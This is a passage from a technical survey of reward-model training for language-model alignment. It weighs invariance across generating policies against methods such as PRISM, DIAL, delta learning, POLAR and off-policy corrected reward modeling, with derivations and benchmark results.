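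There is also some evidence that reward models transfer to a new policy. The best-of-$n$ test used a Gemma 2 model as the policy, which is newer than UltraFeedback and so can't have been in its pool. But comparing reward models on one new policy doesn't show how much accuracy either of them lost when the policy changed.

### PRISM: invariance to a list of features

Crome's researchers don't need to know which attributes are spurious. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, start from a list. Simple rules measure length and the variety of the vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Their method, PRISM, changes the pairwise loss to

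$$-\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}\big(r_\theta, \Phi_j\big)^2$$

where $m$ is the margin between winner and loser and $\Phi_j$ is the $j$-th feature on the list. $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features. It demands a slightly larger margin on pairs where the listed features can't explain the choice. The shift is small, because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. The other term penalizes any correlation, within a training batch, between the score and a listed feature.

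An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the same base and 87.0% for the next best method. On RM-Bench, which combines subtle content errors with variations in style, it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the runner-up. The RM-Bench baselines had different training data, so the 0.9-point lead is weak evidence of the penalty's effect.

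Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's scores have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, unlike an ordinary reward model's. Yet on the benchmark's hard comparisons, PRISM was correct 46.9% of the time, worse than chance, while the best baseline reached 53.0%. Something misleading still influences its scores despite the near-zero measured correlations.

In principle, PRISM's list of features could include the author. Let $\Phi_j$ be 1 for responses by A and 0 for responses by B. Its correlation with the score is then zero exactly when A and B have the same average score. This condition is the weak version of indistinguishable representations, and the correctness reward fails it whenever A is correct more often than B. The existing list poses a similar risk because it includes helpfulness. If GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings are at all accurate, a reward model whose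 scores don't correlate with them fails to measure part of what it should.

### Group invariant learning: easy and hard responses

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, applied invariance to reinforcement learning itself. They had no group labels, so they trained a classifier to sort the policy's responses into two groups whose average returns (accumulated rewards) differ as much as possible. The policy then maximizes its overall return minus a penalty on the variance between the groups. The method also relaxes the KL penalty on responses from the low-return group so the policy can explore more there.

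With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred the results to those of PPO with an ordinary KL penalty:

| Task | Full method: won / lost | Without the variance penalty: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40.4% / 25.9% | 31.1% / 30.1% |
| Requests for help | 29.5% / 6.7% | 23.4% / 19.5% |
| Summaries | 34.1% / 17.7% | 29.3% / 24.4% |

Human judges gave similar verdicts on the full method. Most of the benefit disappears without the variance penalty, so invariance between groups did contribute.

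It has little relevance to reward models, however. The groups were easy and hard cases for a single policy, and the reward model stayed fixed. If that reward model scores bullet points too highly, a policy can gain the excess reward in both groups and still satisfy the penalty. The idea of inferring groups could still help developers whose preference data doesn't record who wrote each response.

### DIAL: from labelled domains to unlabelled ones

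DIAL, Wu and Choudhury's adversarial method, is closer to the proposal because it changes the reward model's features. It needs preference labels in a source domain and only unlabelled responses in a target domain. While the reward model fits the source labels, the Wasserstein penalty makes the features of the two domains more similar.

A bound on the error in the target domain motivates the method:

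$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average probability the reward model gives to the wrong response, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of prompts and responses. $K$ is now the most the score can change per unit of distance between two texts. The factor of one half arises because a pair has two responses and the slope of $\sigma$ is at most a quarter. With $K = 1$ and a distance of 0.2, moving to the target adds at most 0.1 to the error.

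The bound also needs responses that are close together to be about equally good, a condition the proof leaves implicit. If every good response in the source lies next to a bad one in the target, and every bad one next to a good one, the distance is tiny, but a smooth reward model that is right in the source will score the target's bad responses above its good ones. Wu and Choudhury describe such a failure among their method's limitations, using a toy task in which the model has to pick the odd item out of a list of foods. If the source has one vegetable among fruits and the target has one fruit among vegetables, the model can merge its features for fruits and vegetables and still learn the false rule "not fruit".

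In practice, the toy task went fairly well. Across 20 combinations of source and target category, average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 55.9%, where guessing gives 20%, and DIAL helped in every combination. The four main experiments used more realistic data and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
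| English Reddit answers | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
| Reddit answers in formal rewriting | The original, informal answers | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
| 10 safety comparisons | 130,000 examples from the same dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short fragments of student arguments | Full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human grades.

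The formal rewriting experiment most resembles a change of policy. A larger Gemma model rewrote the source answers and people wrote the target answers, so the author and style differ but the kind of content is the same. DIAL recovered a little over half of the gap between source labels and target labels. But rewriting and translation leave the proportion of good answers roughly unchanged, so the features of the two domains can match without hiding a difference in quality. The same isn't true of policies that differ in skill. In the safety experiment, source and target come from the same distribution, so the large gain shows the value of unlabelled data when labels are scarce. The essays differ most from their source, and on them DIAL recovered only about a seventh of the gap. A baseline that saw no essays in training did about as well, at 0.562.

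### The current policy as the target domain

Another experiment by Wu and Choudhury directly tests invariance between generating policies, though on a small scale. The source domain is a fixed set of preference data, and the target domain is whatever the current policy writes. They used 227 prompts from XSTest, which contains both questions a model should answer and questions it should refuse. Many are easy to misread, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a larger Llama model judged a response good if the policy complied or refused as it should.

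Training alternated between two steps for 20 epochs. The policy trained with PPO for one epoch and generated one response to each prompt. DIAL then adapted the reward model so that its features for these new responses resembled its features for the labelled data. On average over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Wu and Choudhury report these results only as curves.

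The result favours invariance, but other explanations remain open. The adapted reward model received extra training throughout the run, and it was not compared with one that received the same training without the adversarial penalty. Because the adaptation was repeated, the experiment also partly tests the effect of keeping the reward model up to date. It would be harder to make a reward model invariant before reinforcement learning began and then keep it fixed. *MetaRM* (2024) also uses the current policy's unlabelled responses, but it trains the reward model to keep their scores apart. This keeps the reward model up to date without requiring invariance.

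Matching the features perfectly could also give good responses low scores. Half the responses in preference pairs are losers, so perfectly matched features would make half of the policy's responses look like losers too. If the policy learns to respond properly 90% of the time, at least 40% of all its responses would get undeservedly low scores. Wu and Choudhury gave the penalty a weight of only 0.01 in their general settings, so the match was probably loose, which may explain why this harm didn't prevent the improvement.

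### Several authors as several environments

The full proposal would take preference data from several policies, treat each policy or pair of policies as an environment, and train one reward model to be invariant across them. No published experiment seems to do this for a language reward model. Related work bases its environments on the prompts. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses different wordings of the same intent, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses an adversarial network to remove information about the type of prompt.

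Robotics is the only field here with a test on several authors. In one experiment by Ovinnikov and colleagues, groups of simulated experts cross a grid to the same corner by different routes, with many more examples of some routes than of others. Training on the pooled examples overfitted to the demonstrated routes and partly failed to recover a useful reward. With the invariance penalty, the learned reward accounted for the different routes. The argument predicts this result if a route corresponds to a style and the corner to a good answer.

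The results on simulated walking robots are less clear-cut. For a one-legged hopper with altered body mass, true performance was 78 without a penalty and 3,335 with the invariance penalty, but it reached 3,383 with a generic smoothness penalty that does not use the expert's identity. Some of the benefit therefore comes from regularization in general. For a humanoid, however, the invariance penalty raised performance from 4,452 to 5,108, while the smoothness penalty lowered it to 1,789. The experts in these tests were also noisy copies of trained policies, so they differed from one another far less than the models in a typical preference dataset do.

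Researchers could run a language version on existing data. UltraFeedback labels each response with which of its 17 models wrote it, so they could train on responses from some of the models, treating each model as an environment, and test on responses from the others.

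## The case against: policies differ in quality, and the difference is signal

GPT-4 usually writes better responses than the weaker models in UltraFeedback's pool, so a reward model that predicts the labels well will give GPT-4's responses higher scores on average. If an invariance penalty applies to this gap, the reward model can reduce the penalty only by making mistakes. The minimum number of mistakes follows from work on domain adaptation, which studies how to transfer a classifier from a labelled source domain to an unlabelled target domain.

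### A lower bound on the error

Suppose annotators mark single responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and accept 80% of policy A's responses and 40% of B's, the same rates as in the earlier example. Let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the shares of each policy's responses that a classifier gets wrong. For any classifier that works from features $\varphi$, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that

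$$\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}(Y_A, Y_B) - d_{JS}(\varphi_A, \varphi_B)\Big)^2$$

as long as the labels $Y$ differ between the policies at least as much as the features do. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With $M$ for the even mixture of $P$ and $Q$, and logarithms to base 2, it is

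$$d_{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}$$

The proof is short. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions for A and B can't be further apart than the features are. Within one policy, the distance between true and predicted labels is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Going from A's true labels to A's predictions, then to B's predictions and B's true labels, gives

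$$d_{JS}(Y_A, Y_B) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_A} + d_{JS}(\varphi_A, \varphi_B) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_B}$$

and the bound follows because $(a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2 + b^2)$.

If the representations are indistinguishable, the distance between the features is zero. The squared distance between acceptance rates of 80% and 40% is 0.125, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.06.

A simple argument gives a much larger figure. If the features have the same distribution under both policies, the classifier accepts the same share $q$ of each policy's responses. It gets at least $|0.8 - q|$ of A's responses wrong and at least $|0.4 - q|$ of B's, and these add up to at least 0.4 for every $q$. In an equal mix, the classifier therefore misjudges at least one response in five.

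The same argument covers imperfect matching. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of features. The acceptance rates can differ by up to $\delta$, so the errors add up to at least $0.4 - \delta$. A weak penalty that leaves $\delta$ above 0.4 need not reduce accuracy. This fits the guess that Wu and Choudhury's reward model avoided losing accuracy because their penalty weight was small.

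Matching feature distributions across policies isn't safe even when the policies are equally good. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't the tightest possible, and give an example in which it is zero but the error rates add up to 1. Something similar could happen with policies. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's longer answers are the careful ones, while B's longer answers ramble. A feature that measures length relative to the policy's own average has the same distribution under both, but any rule based on it that is right about A's answers is wrong about B's.

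The researchers also tested adversarial matching on three sets of digit images with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the unlabelled target set rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern, although the classifier may also have matched some digits to the wrong ones. A developer who monitored only the labelled source data would have kept training well past the peak in target accuracy.

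### When policies already overlap

Matching can also be unnecessary. To score B's responses well, a reward model trained on A's responses needs enough examples of each kind of response that B writes, even if A and B write each kind at different rates. Both policies in the earlier example write correct and wrong answers, with and without bullets. The total variation distance between their mixes is 0.8, so a matching penalty would be large. But even the rarest combination makes up 2% of A's responses, so a large sample from A alone contains plenty of every kind.

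Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, make this argument for domain adaptation in general. They describe matching as "often too strict" when domains partly overlap and label rates differ, and in their examples training on the source labels alone often did better than matching. They also show that the usual distances can be misleading. In one pair of problems, the MMD is smaller where part of the target lies outside the source's support than where the source covers the target completely. Their alternative counts only regions where the source has too few examples and the target has at least as many. With a threshold of 1%, this measure is zero for the move from A to B.

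Two language models rarely write the same long text, so the overlap between them has to come from features that ignore some of the differences between texts. The relationship between these incomplete features and preference can then depend on which model wrote the text. Johansson and colleagues construct a case with two candidate features, each with the same distribution in the source and target domains. Both predict every source label correctly, but only one also predicts every target label, while the other gets them all wrong. No penalty on the feature distributions can distinguish the two, so a developer would need labels from the target domain.

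### What happens to pairs

The bound applies to judgements of single responses, but reward models learn from pairs. If the two responses in each pair appear in random order, the first one wins half the time, whether both come from policy A, both come from policy B, or one comes from each. The label rates are then equal and the bound is zero. The harm remains, but only in comparisons between responses from different policies.

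To see how large it is, suppose A's and B's scores have the same distribution on every prompt, and convert each score to its percentile in that distribution. Suppose also that the reward model puts A's wrong answers in the bottom 20% and its correct ones in the top 80%, and puts B's wrong answers in the bottom 60% and its correct ones in the top 40%. It then orders every within-policy pair correctly. But half of A's correct answers lie between the 20th and 60th percentiles, and so do two-thirds of B's wrong ones. Among A–B pairs in which only A is correct, both responses therefore fall in that range a third of the time, and the reward model misorders half of those pairs. These errors make up 14% of all A–B pairs with exactly one correct response, and no reward model with matching score distributions can do better.

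In reinforcement learning, PPO compares each response with the current policy's expected score for the prompt. If the reward model wrongly subtracted half a point from everything the current policy wrote, the comparison would cancel the error. On this view, a developer could give up accuracy in comparing responses from different policies without losing anything the training algorithm uses.

This works only if the current policy has one way of answering. Suppose it answers a prompt in A's manner with probability $\alpha$ and in B's manner otherwise. With $\bar r_A$ and $\bar r_B$ for the average scores of the two manners, its expected score and the effect of shifting toward A's manner are

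$$J(\alpha) = \alpha\, \bar r_A + (1 - \alpha)\, \bar r_B, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\alpha} = \bar r_A - \bar r_B$$

With the correctness reward, the slope is 0.4, and training moves the policy toward the manner that produces twice as many correct answers. With matched scores, the slope is zero. The policy still learns to prefer correct answers within each manner, but the reward no longer favors one manner over the other. If A's manner consists of checking the arithmetic before answering, the penalty has removed the reward for checking, which is the habit the developer most wanted to teach.

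So the damage depends on how varied the current policy's responses are, and is probably small for a policy that already answers everything in the same way. Developers also use reward models outside the policy gradient, to choose among several models' responses or to compare checkpoints. Both uses depend directly on comparing responses from different policies.

### Forms of invariance that escape the bound

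The natural reply is to match the features separately among acceptable responses and among unacceptable ones:

$$P(\varphi \mid \text{A}, y) = P(\varphi \mid \text{B}, y) \quad \text{for each label } y$$

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) call this condition generalized label shift in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. A perfect classifier satisfies it however much the acceptance rates differ. They proved that, under this condition, $\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B$ is at most twice the classifier's error rate on the class it handles worse in the source domain. If A is the source, and the classifier errs on at most 5% of A's acceptable responses and at most 5% of its unacceptable ones, then $\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B$ is at most 0.10.

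Checking the condition directly requires labels for responses from both policies. If B's responses have none, a developer can reweight A's responses so that their acceptance rate matches B's. Each acceptable response from A gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each unacceptable one a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The penalty then compares B's features with A's reweighted features, so B's lower quality no longer counts as a violation.

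The weights depend on B's true acceptance rate, which the developer has to estimate. Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of A's acceptable responses and 20% of its unacceptable ones. If the same rates hold for B, and the classifier accepts 48% of B's responses, then B's true acceptance rate $p$ solves $0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.48$, which gives 40%. The researchers use a more general version of this calculation. Adding the reweighting to three existing methods improved all of them, with the largest gains where label proportions differed most.

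However, the estimate assumes that the classifier is equally reliable on both policies, and a shortcut feature undermines that assumption. Suppose the classifier is biased towards bullets, which B seldom uses, and so accepts only 70% of B's acceptable responses and 10% of its unacceptable ones. It then accepts 34% of B's responses overall, and the same equation gives an estimate that 20% of B's responses are acceptable, when the true figure is 40%. The penalty would then push the features toward the wrong target.

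Preference labels provide only two classes, winners and losers, so the earlier problem remains that winning essays can differ in quality. UltraFeedback's scores for individual responses would define the classes better, if GPT-4's scores mean the same thing for every author.

Adding this penalty to the original one doesn't help either. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, proved that the two kinds of matching are incompatible when label rates differ and the classes have distinct features. In the example, satisfying both would require

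$$0.8\,P_{\text{good}} + 0.2\,P_{\text{bad}} = 0.4\,P_{\text{good}} + 0.6\,P_{\text{bad}}$$

where $P_{\text{good}}$ and $P_{\text{bad}}$ are the feature distributions of acceptable and unacceptable responses. This holds only if the two are identical, which would leave the classifier with no way to distinguish good from bad.

The same-optimal-head requirement avoids the bound more simply, because it doesn't restrict how often each policy produces any feature. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to require representations to be indistinguishable across policies of unequal skill, but it isn't an argument against invariance in general.

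### Delta learning: the larger model wins

If knowing which policy wrote a response helps predict its quality, developers can use that information instead of hiding it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the annotator-free method mentioned earlier, which always labels the larger model's response the winner, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. For each prompt, they paired a response from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

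They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs. DPO raises the probability of winners relative to losers without training a separate reward model. The model came from the Tülu 3 project, which publishes its training data. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which has responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0.

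The larger Qwen model was only about as good as the model being trained, with an average of 57.5. A weaker pair, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model as winner and a 0.5-billion-parameter model as loser, also raised the average, to 59.3, although the winner's own average was 45.8. The improvement can't come from imitating better answers, so it must come from the difference between the two responses.

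GPT-4o, as judge, agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9, so correcting the other fifth of the labels brought no benefit. The largest gain, from 12.2 to 36.1, was on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses and style may affect the verdict. But the average over the other ten benchmarks also rose by more than four points.

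A reward model with indistinguishable representations could learn nothing from such data. If the features match on every prompt, it prefers the larger model's response half the time, and its loss can't fall below 0.69, the loss from guessing. An ordinary reward model could learn from the same data, and the benchmark results suggest that at least part of what it learned would be about quality.

Experiments with other pairs suggest that the quality gap matters. Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, results improved as the gap between the two models' average GPT-4o ratings grew, then levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale. In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller Llama model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels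 lowered it to 63.2. But training a model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter versions made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses that were all much better than the trained model's own.

They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression. A student classifier learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher to those of a weaker one. If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the two teachers' parameter vectors, scaled to unit length, the average update moves the student in the direction

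$$\theta_c - \theta_r$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the ideal parameters. The stronger teacher is by definition better aligned with $\theta^*$, so the difference between the two teachers' parameters points partly toward $\theta^*$ even when both teachers are poor. The rest is noise, which does harm if it reinforces the student's errors. In high dimensions, randomly chosen teachers rarely produce noise of that kind. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student that is 80% accurate.

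The most worrying assumption is that teachers are chosen at random. Language models of different sizes have systematically different habits, and a student may share the larger model's habits. In the researchers' own formatting experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After they trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had three headings, the average stayed at 6.1. Training on differences amplifies whatever separates preferred responses from rejected ones, whether better reasoning or one extra heading. Curci and colleagues have since challenged delta learning on related grounds.

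### POLAR: learning to recognize policies

A reward model can also learn from authorship without labelling any author as better. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from the formula for the optimal policy in reinforcement learning. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

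A reward is thus a measure of how a desired policy differs from the initial one. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to detect such differences before it sees any preferences. The model receives a prompt $x$, a reference response and a candidate. Policy A writes two responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and policy B writes one, $b$. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, a_1, a_2) - r_\theta(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

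so the score rises when the candidate seems to come from the author of the reference. The loss is lowest when the score equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much likelier the candidate is from the reference's author than from another policy in the pool. This closely parallels the formula above, with the reference's author as the desired policy.

The pool contained 184 policies: 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 training checkpoints of one other model. They produced 3.6 trillion tokens, nearly all of them continuations of ordinary documents.

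Fine-tuning then introduces human preferences. Annotators rank three responses to a prompt, and the model learns that the second-best is closer to the best than the worst is:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_1, y_2) - r_\theta(x, y_1, y_3)\big)$$

As the researchers describe the method, all three responses come from one policy, so authorship can't explain the ranking. In practice, the 150,000 fine-tuning examples often mixed responses from different models. When a prompt from an existing dataset came with two responses, the researchers added a third from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuning data therefore probably still contained some of the authorship signal.

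In tests, the reward models chose between the second- and third-ranked responses to a prompt, with the top-ranked one as the reference. On science and mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 54.8% for the existing reward model that the researchers use for comparison to 81.0% for POLAR with 7 billion parameters. On creative writing, it rose from 57.9% to 85.5%. Most of the gain on science questions, however, came from the reference response, as the researchers' own ablations show:

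| Reward model | Science and maths accuracy | Average accuracy | Policy's benchmark average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full method | 81.0% | 76.3% | 63.2 |
| 7B, no policy recognition | 77.4% | 76.5% | 60.8 |
| 7B, no policy recognition or reference | 54.8% | 70.8% | 59.7 |
| 1.8B, full method | 79.8% | 74.0% | 62.6 |
| 1.8B, no policy recognition | 75.0% | 72.6% | 59.5 |
| 1.8B, no policy recognition or reference | 59.5% | 63.3% | 57.6 |

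The last column is for an 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 model, which started at 56.5. Pre-training the reward model to recognize policies added 2.4 points with the larger reward model and 3.1 with the smaller, even though it hardly changed average accuracy on preference pairs. This is good evidence that a reward model can benefit from features that reveal which policy wrote a response. Making representations indistinguishable across policies would remove that information.

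POLAR scores a response against a reference, so the same response can score well against one reference and badly against another. It therefore isn't evidence for giving some policies a fixed bonus. But it does reward stylistic resemblance to the reference. In one example from Dou and colleagues, the task is to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", and the reference states the correct answer in one sentence. An exact copy scores 0.7, a correct answer that first spells out the word scores −6.5, and a wrong answer in the reference's wording scores −9.5. Spelling out the word thus lowers the score about 70% as much as giving the wrong answer. POLAR ranks these responses sensibly, but it fails the requirement that a change of style leave the score unchanged, and training on it strongly rewards a policy for copying the reference's style.

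### Policy labels in robotics

The case for invariance assumed that knowing the author adds nothing once the reader has the full text. That assumption can fail in robotics. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, study preferences between short clips of a robot's behaviour. A clip may end before the task does, and chance affects what happens next. Without knowing which policy controlled the robot, a learner can't tell whether a poor result came from the policy or from chance.

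Their preference model therefore takes the policy as an input. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy can expect from situation $s$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ the return from taking action $a$ and then continuing with policy $\pi$. The score of a clip is the sum over its steps of

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

which is the negative of the regret, the amount lost by not following the best policy. The chance that one clip beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. Two identical clips can therefore have different scores if different policies produced them, because a poor policy is likely to waste a good start.

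The researchers tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door. With data from one kind of policy and a single comparison per clip, it succeeded in 72% of attempts on average, compared with 51% for a similar method that assumes the best policy produced every clip. With a mixture of policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time, the figures were 66% and 40%. Replacing the true policy labels with guesses made little difference with data from one kind of policy but hurt performance considerably with the mixture.

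The experiment favours the method because a trained critic labelled the clips by estimated regret, the same quantity that the preference model assumes. People may judge clips differently. The argument also applies only partly to chatbots. As Cho and colleagues point out, outside events don't interfere as a language model responds to a prompt, and an annotator who reads a complete answer doesn't need to predict how it will continue. The policy that produced the work would matter if annotators judged unfinished work, such as the opening steps of a long programming task, because the same promising plan is worth more from a policy that can carry it out.

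## The case for refitting the reward model to the current policy

A third view is that developers should refit the reward model as the policy changes, instead of trying to make it behave the same way across policies. People who argue for and against invariance both assume that one reward model must serve every policy. Reinforcement learning requires less, because at each step the reward model compares only responses by the current policy.

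The case for refitting and the case for invariance both assume that labels depend only on the prompt and the two texts. If that is true, a change of policy is only covariate shift, and an invariance penalty may have nothing to correct.

### Invariant and pooled training under covariate shift

Ahuja and colleagues compared pooled training with invariant risk minimization under covariate shift. They assumed that the model can represent the true function and that every environment covers the full range of inputs. Both methods then reach the same solution with enough data, because the true function is the best predictor in every environment.

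The methods could still differ in how much data they need. Suppose the developer chooses among $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models whose loss never exceeds $L$, and wants to come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible loss with probability $1 - \delta$. Pooled training is sure to manage this with more than

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. For invariant training with many candidates, the 2 in the logarithm becomes a 4. With a million candidates and $\delta = 5\%$, that adds about 4% to the number of examples, so neither method has a real advantage.

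Invariant training does better than pooled training when the data contain a confounder (a hidden factor that influences both the label and some feature of the input) or an anti-causal feature (one that the label influences). In these cases, pooled training relies on the misleading feature no matter how much data it has, while invariant training approaches the right predictor. The proof covers linear and polynomial relationships, and it requires the number of environments to grow with the number of input dimensions. Reward models have thousands of internal features, so even the 136 cross-policy combinations in UltraFeedback would be too few for this guarantee.

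The researchers tested both results on new versions of the coloured digits. In one version, shape always determines the label, and colour matches the label only because of which digits the researchers selected. The match is as strong as in the original experiment and also reverses in the test data, but neither invariant training nor pooled training was clearly better. In a confounded version, colour carries information about which labels are wrong. Invariant training had a test error of 45% and pooled training 70%. Guessing gives 50%, so invariant training did only slightly better than chance.

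The strength of the correlation therefore matters less than whether the misleading feature helps predict the label once the model has used everything else.

### Which case preference data are

When comparisons are blind, a change of policy looks like covariate shift only if the input is the whole text, and a reward model may not capture everything in the text that annotators notice.

In the example of policies A and B, a reward model that often misses wrong answers can predict the A–B labels better by using bullets. The same data then involve covariate shift for the annotator and confounding for the network.

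Like invariance, refitting can remove this shortcut, because bullets don't predict the label when both responses in a pair come from the same policy. Unlike invariance, refitting keeps features that are informative about the current policy's responses but not about other policies' responses.

Other preference data are confounded even for a reader who understands the texts perfectly. In delta learning, model size determines both the label and the style, so the label would reverse if each model had written the other's text. Neither a more capable reward model nor refitting with more labels of the same kind would solve this problem.

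### A reward model that can't be right everywhere

For the two methods to be equivalent, the model must also be able to represent the true function. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it can't, so even the best available model is only an approximation. They attribute overoptimization to covariate shift under this misspecification.

A simple example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the quality of a response of $\ell$ words is

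$$-\frac{(\ell - 200)^2}{10{,}000}$$

so that 200 words is ideal, and suppose the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word. If the training responses have 50 to 150 words, the best fit is a bonus of about 2 points per 100 words. Reinforcement learning on this bonus lengthens the responses past 200 words and keeps going. For responses of 250 to 350 words, the best fit is a deduction of about 2 points per 100 words. Collecting more of the short responses would never reveal this.

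Invariance doesn't help here. If one training policy writes responses under 200 words and the other writes longer ones, the only length bonus that suits both is zero, so the reward model would ignore length. Refitting to the current policy would turn the bonus into a deduction once responses became too long, which would push the policy back toward 200 words. A reward model that could reward length below 200 words and penalize it above, and had enough data on both sides, would need neither invariance nor refitting.

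For the general case, let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the average pairwise loss on pairs written by policy $\pi$. Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters that minimize it for the original policy $\pi_1$, and $\theta_t$ those that minimize it for the current policy $\pi_t$. By definition,

$$L_{\pi_t}(\theta_1) \ge L_{\pi_t}(\theta_t)$$

Under misspecification the gap generally remains even with unlimited data from $\pi_1$. Ordinary training finds $\theta_1$, while the policy update needs $\theta_t$.

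### Reusing old labels

Finding $\theta_t$ seems to require labels on the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues avoid this with importance weighting, a statistical technique that estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Each old pair gets a weight equal to how much likelier it is under the current policy than under the original one:

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi_t(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

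If the current policy is three times as likely to write the winner and twice as likely to write the loser, the pair counts six times.

The preference probability cancels because it is the same whichever policy wrote the responses. The case for invariance rests on the same premise. An old label therefore remains valid under a new policy, and only its importance weight changes. The preference probability would not cancel for delta learning's labels, which depend on which model wrote each response.

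Computing the weights also requires the probability that the original policy gave to each response. Developers know this for their own model but usually not for a closed model such as GPT-4, so UltraFeedback, which includes GPT-4 responses, would be hard to reweight. Reweighting also can't add information about kinds of response that are missing from the old data.

The resulting method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, works in rounds. The policy trains with PPO on 100,000 samples. The researchers then compute the weights, train a new reward model on the old pairs and continue from the current policy. They also measure the KL penalty from the policy at the start of the round instead of from the original model, because the new reward model should be accurate near the current policy.

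They tested this with about 278,000 pairs labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, which also judged the final policies against reference answers:

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
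| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from single runs. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after three rounds, so the gain doesn't depend on one gold model. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

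### How much of the gain comes from the weights

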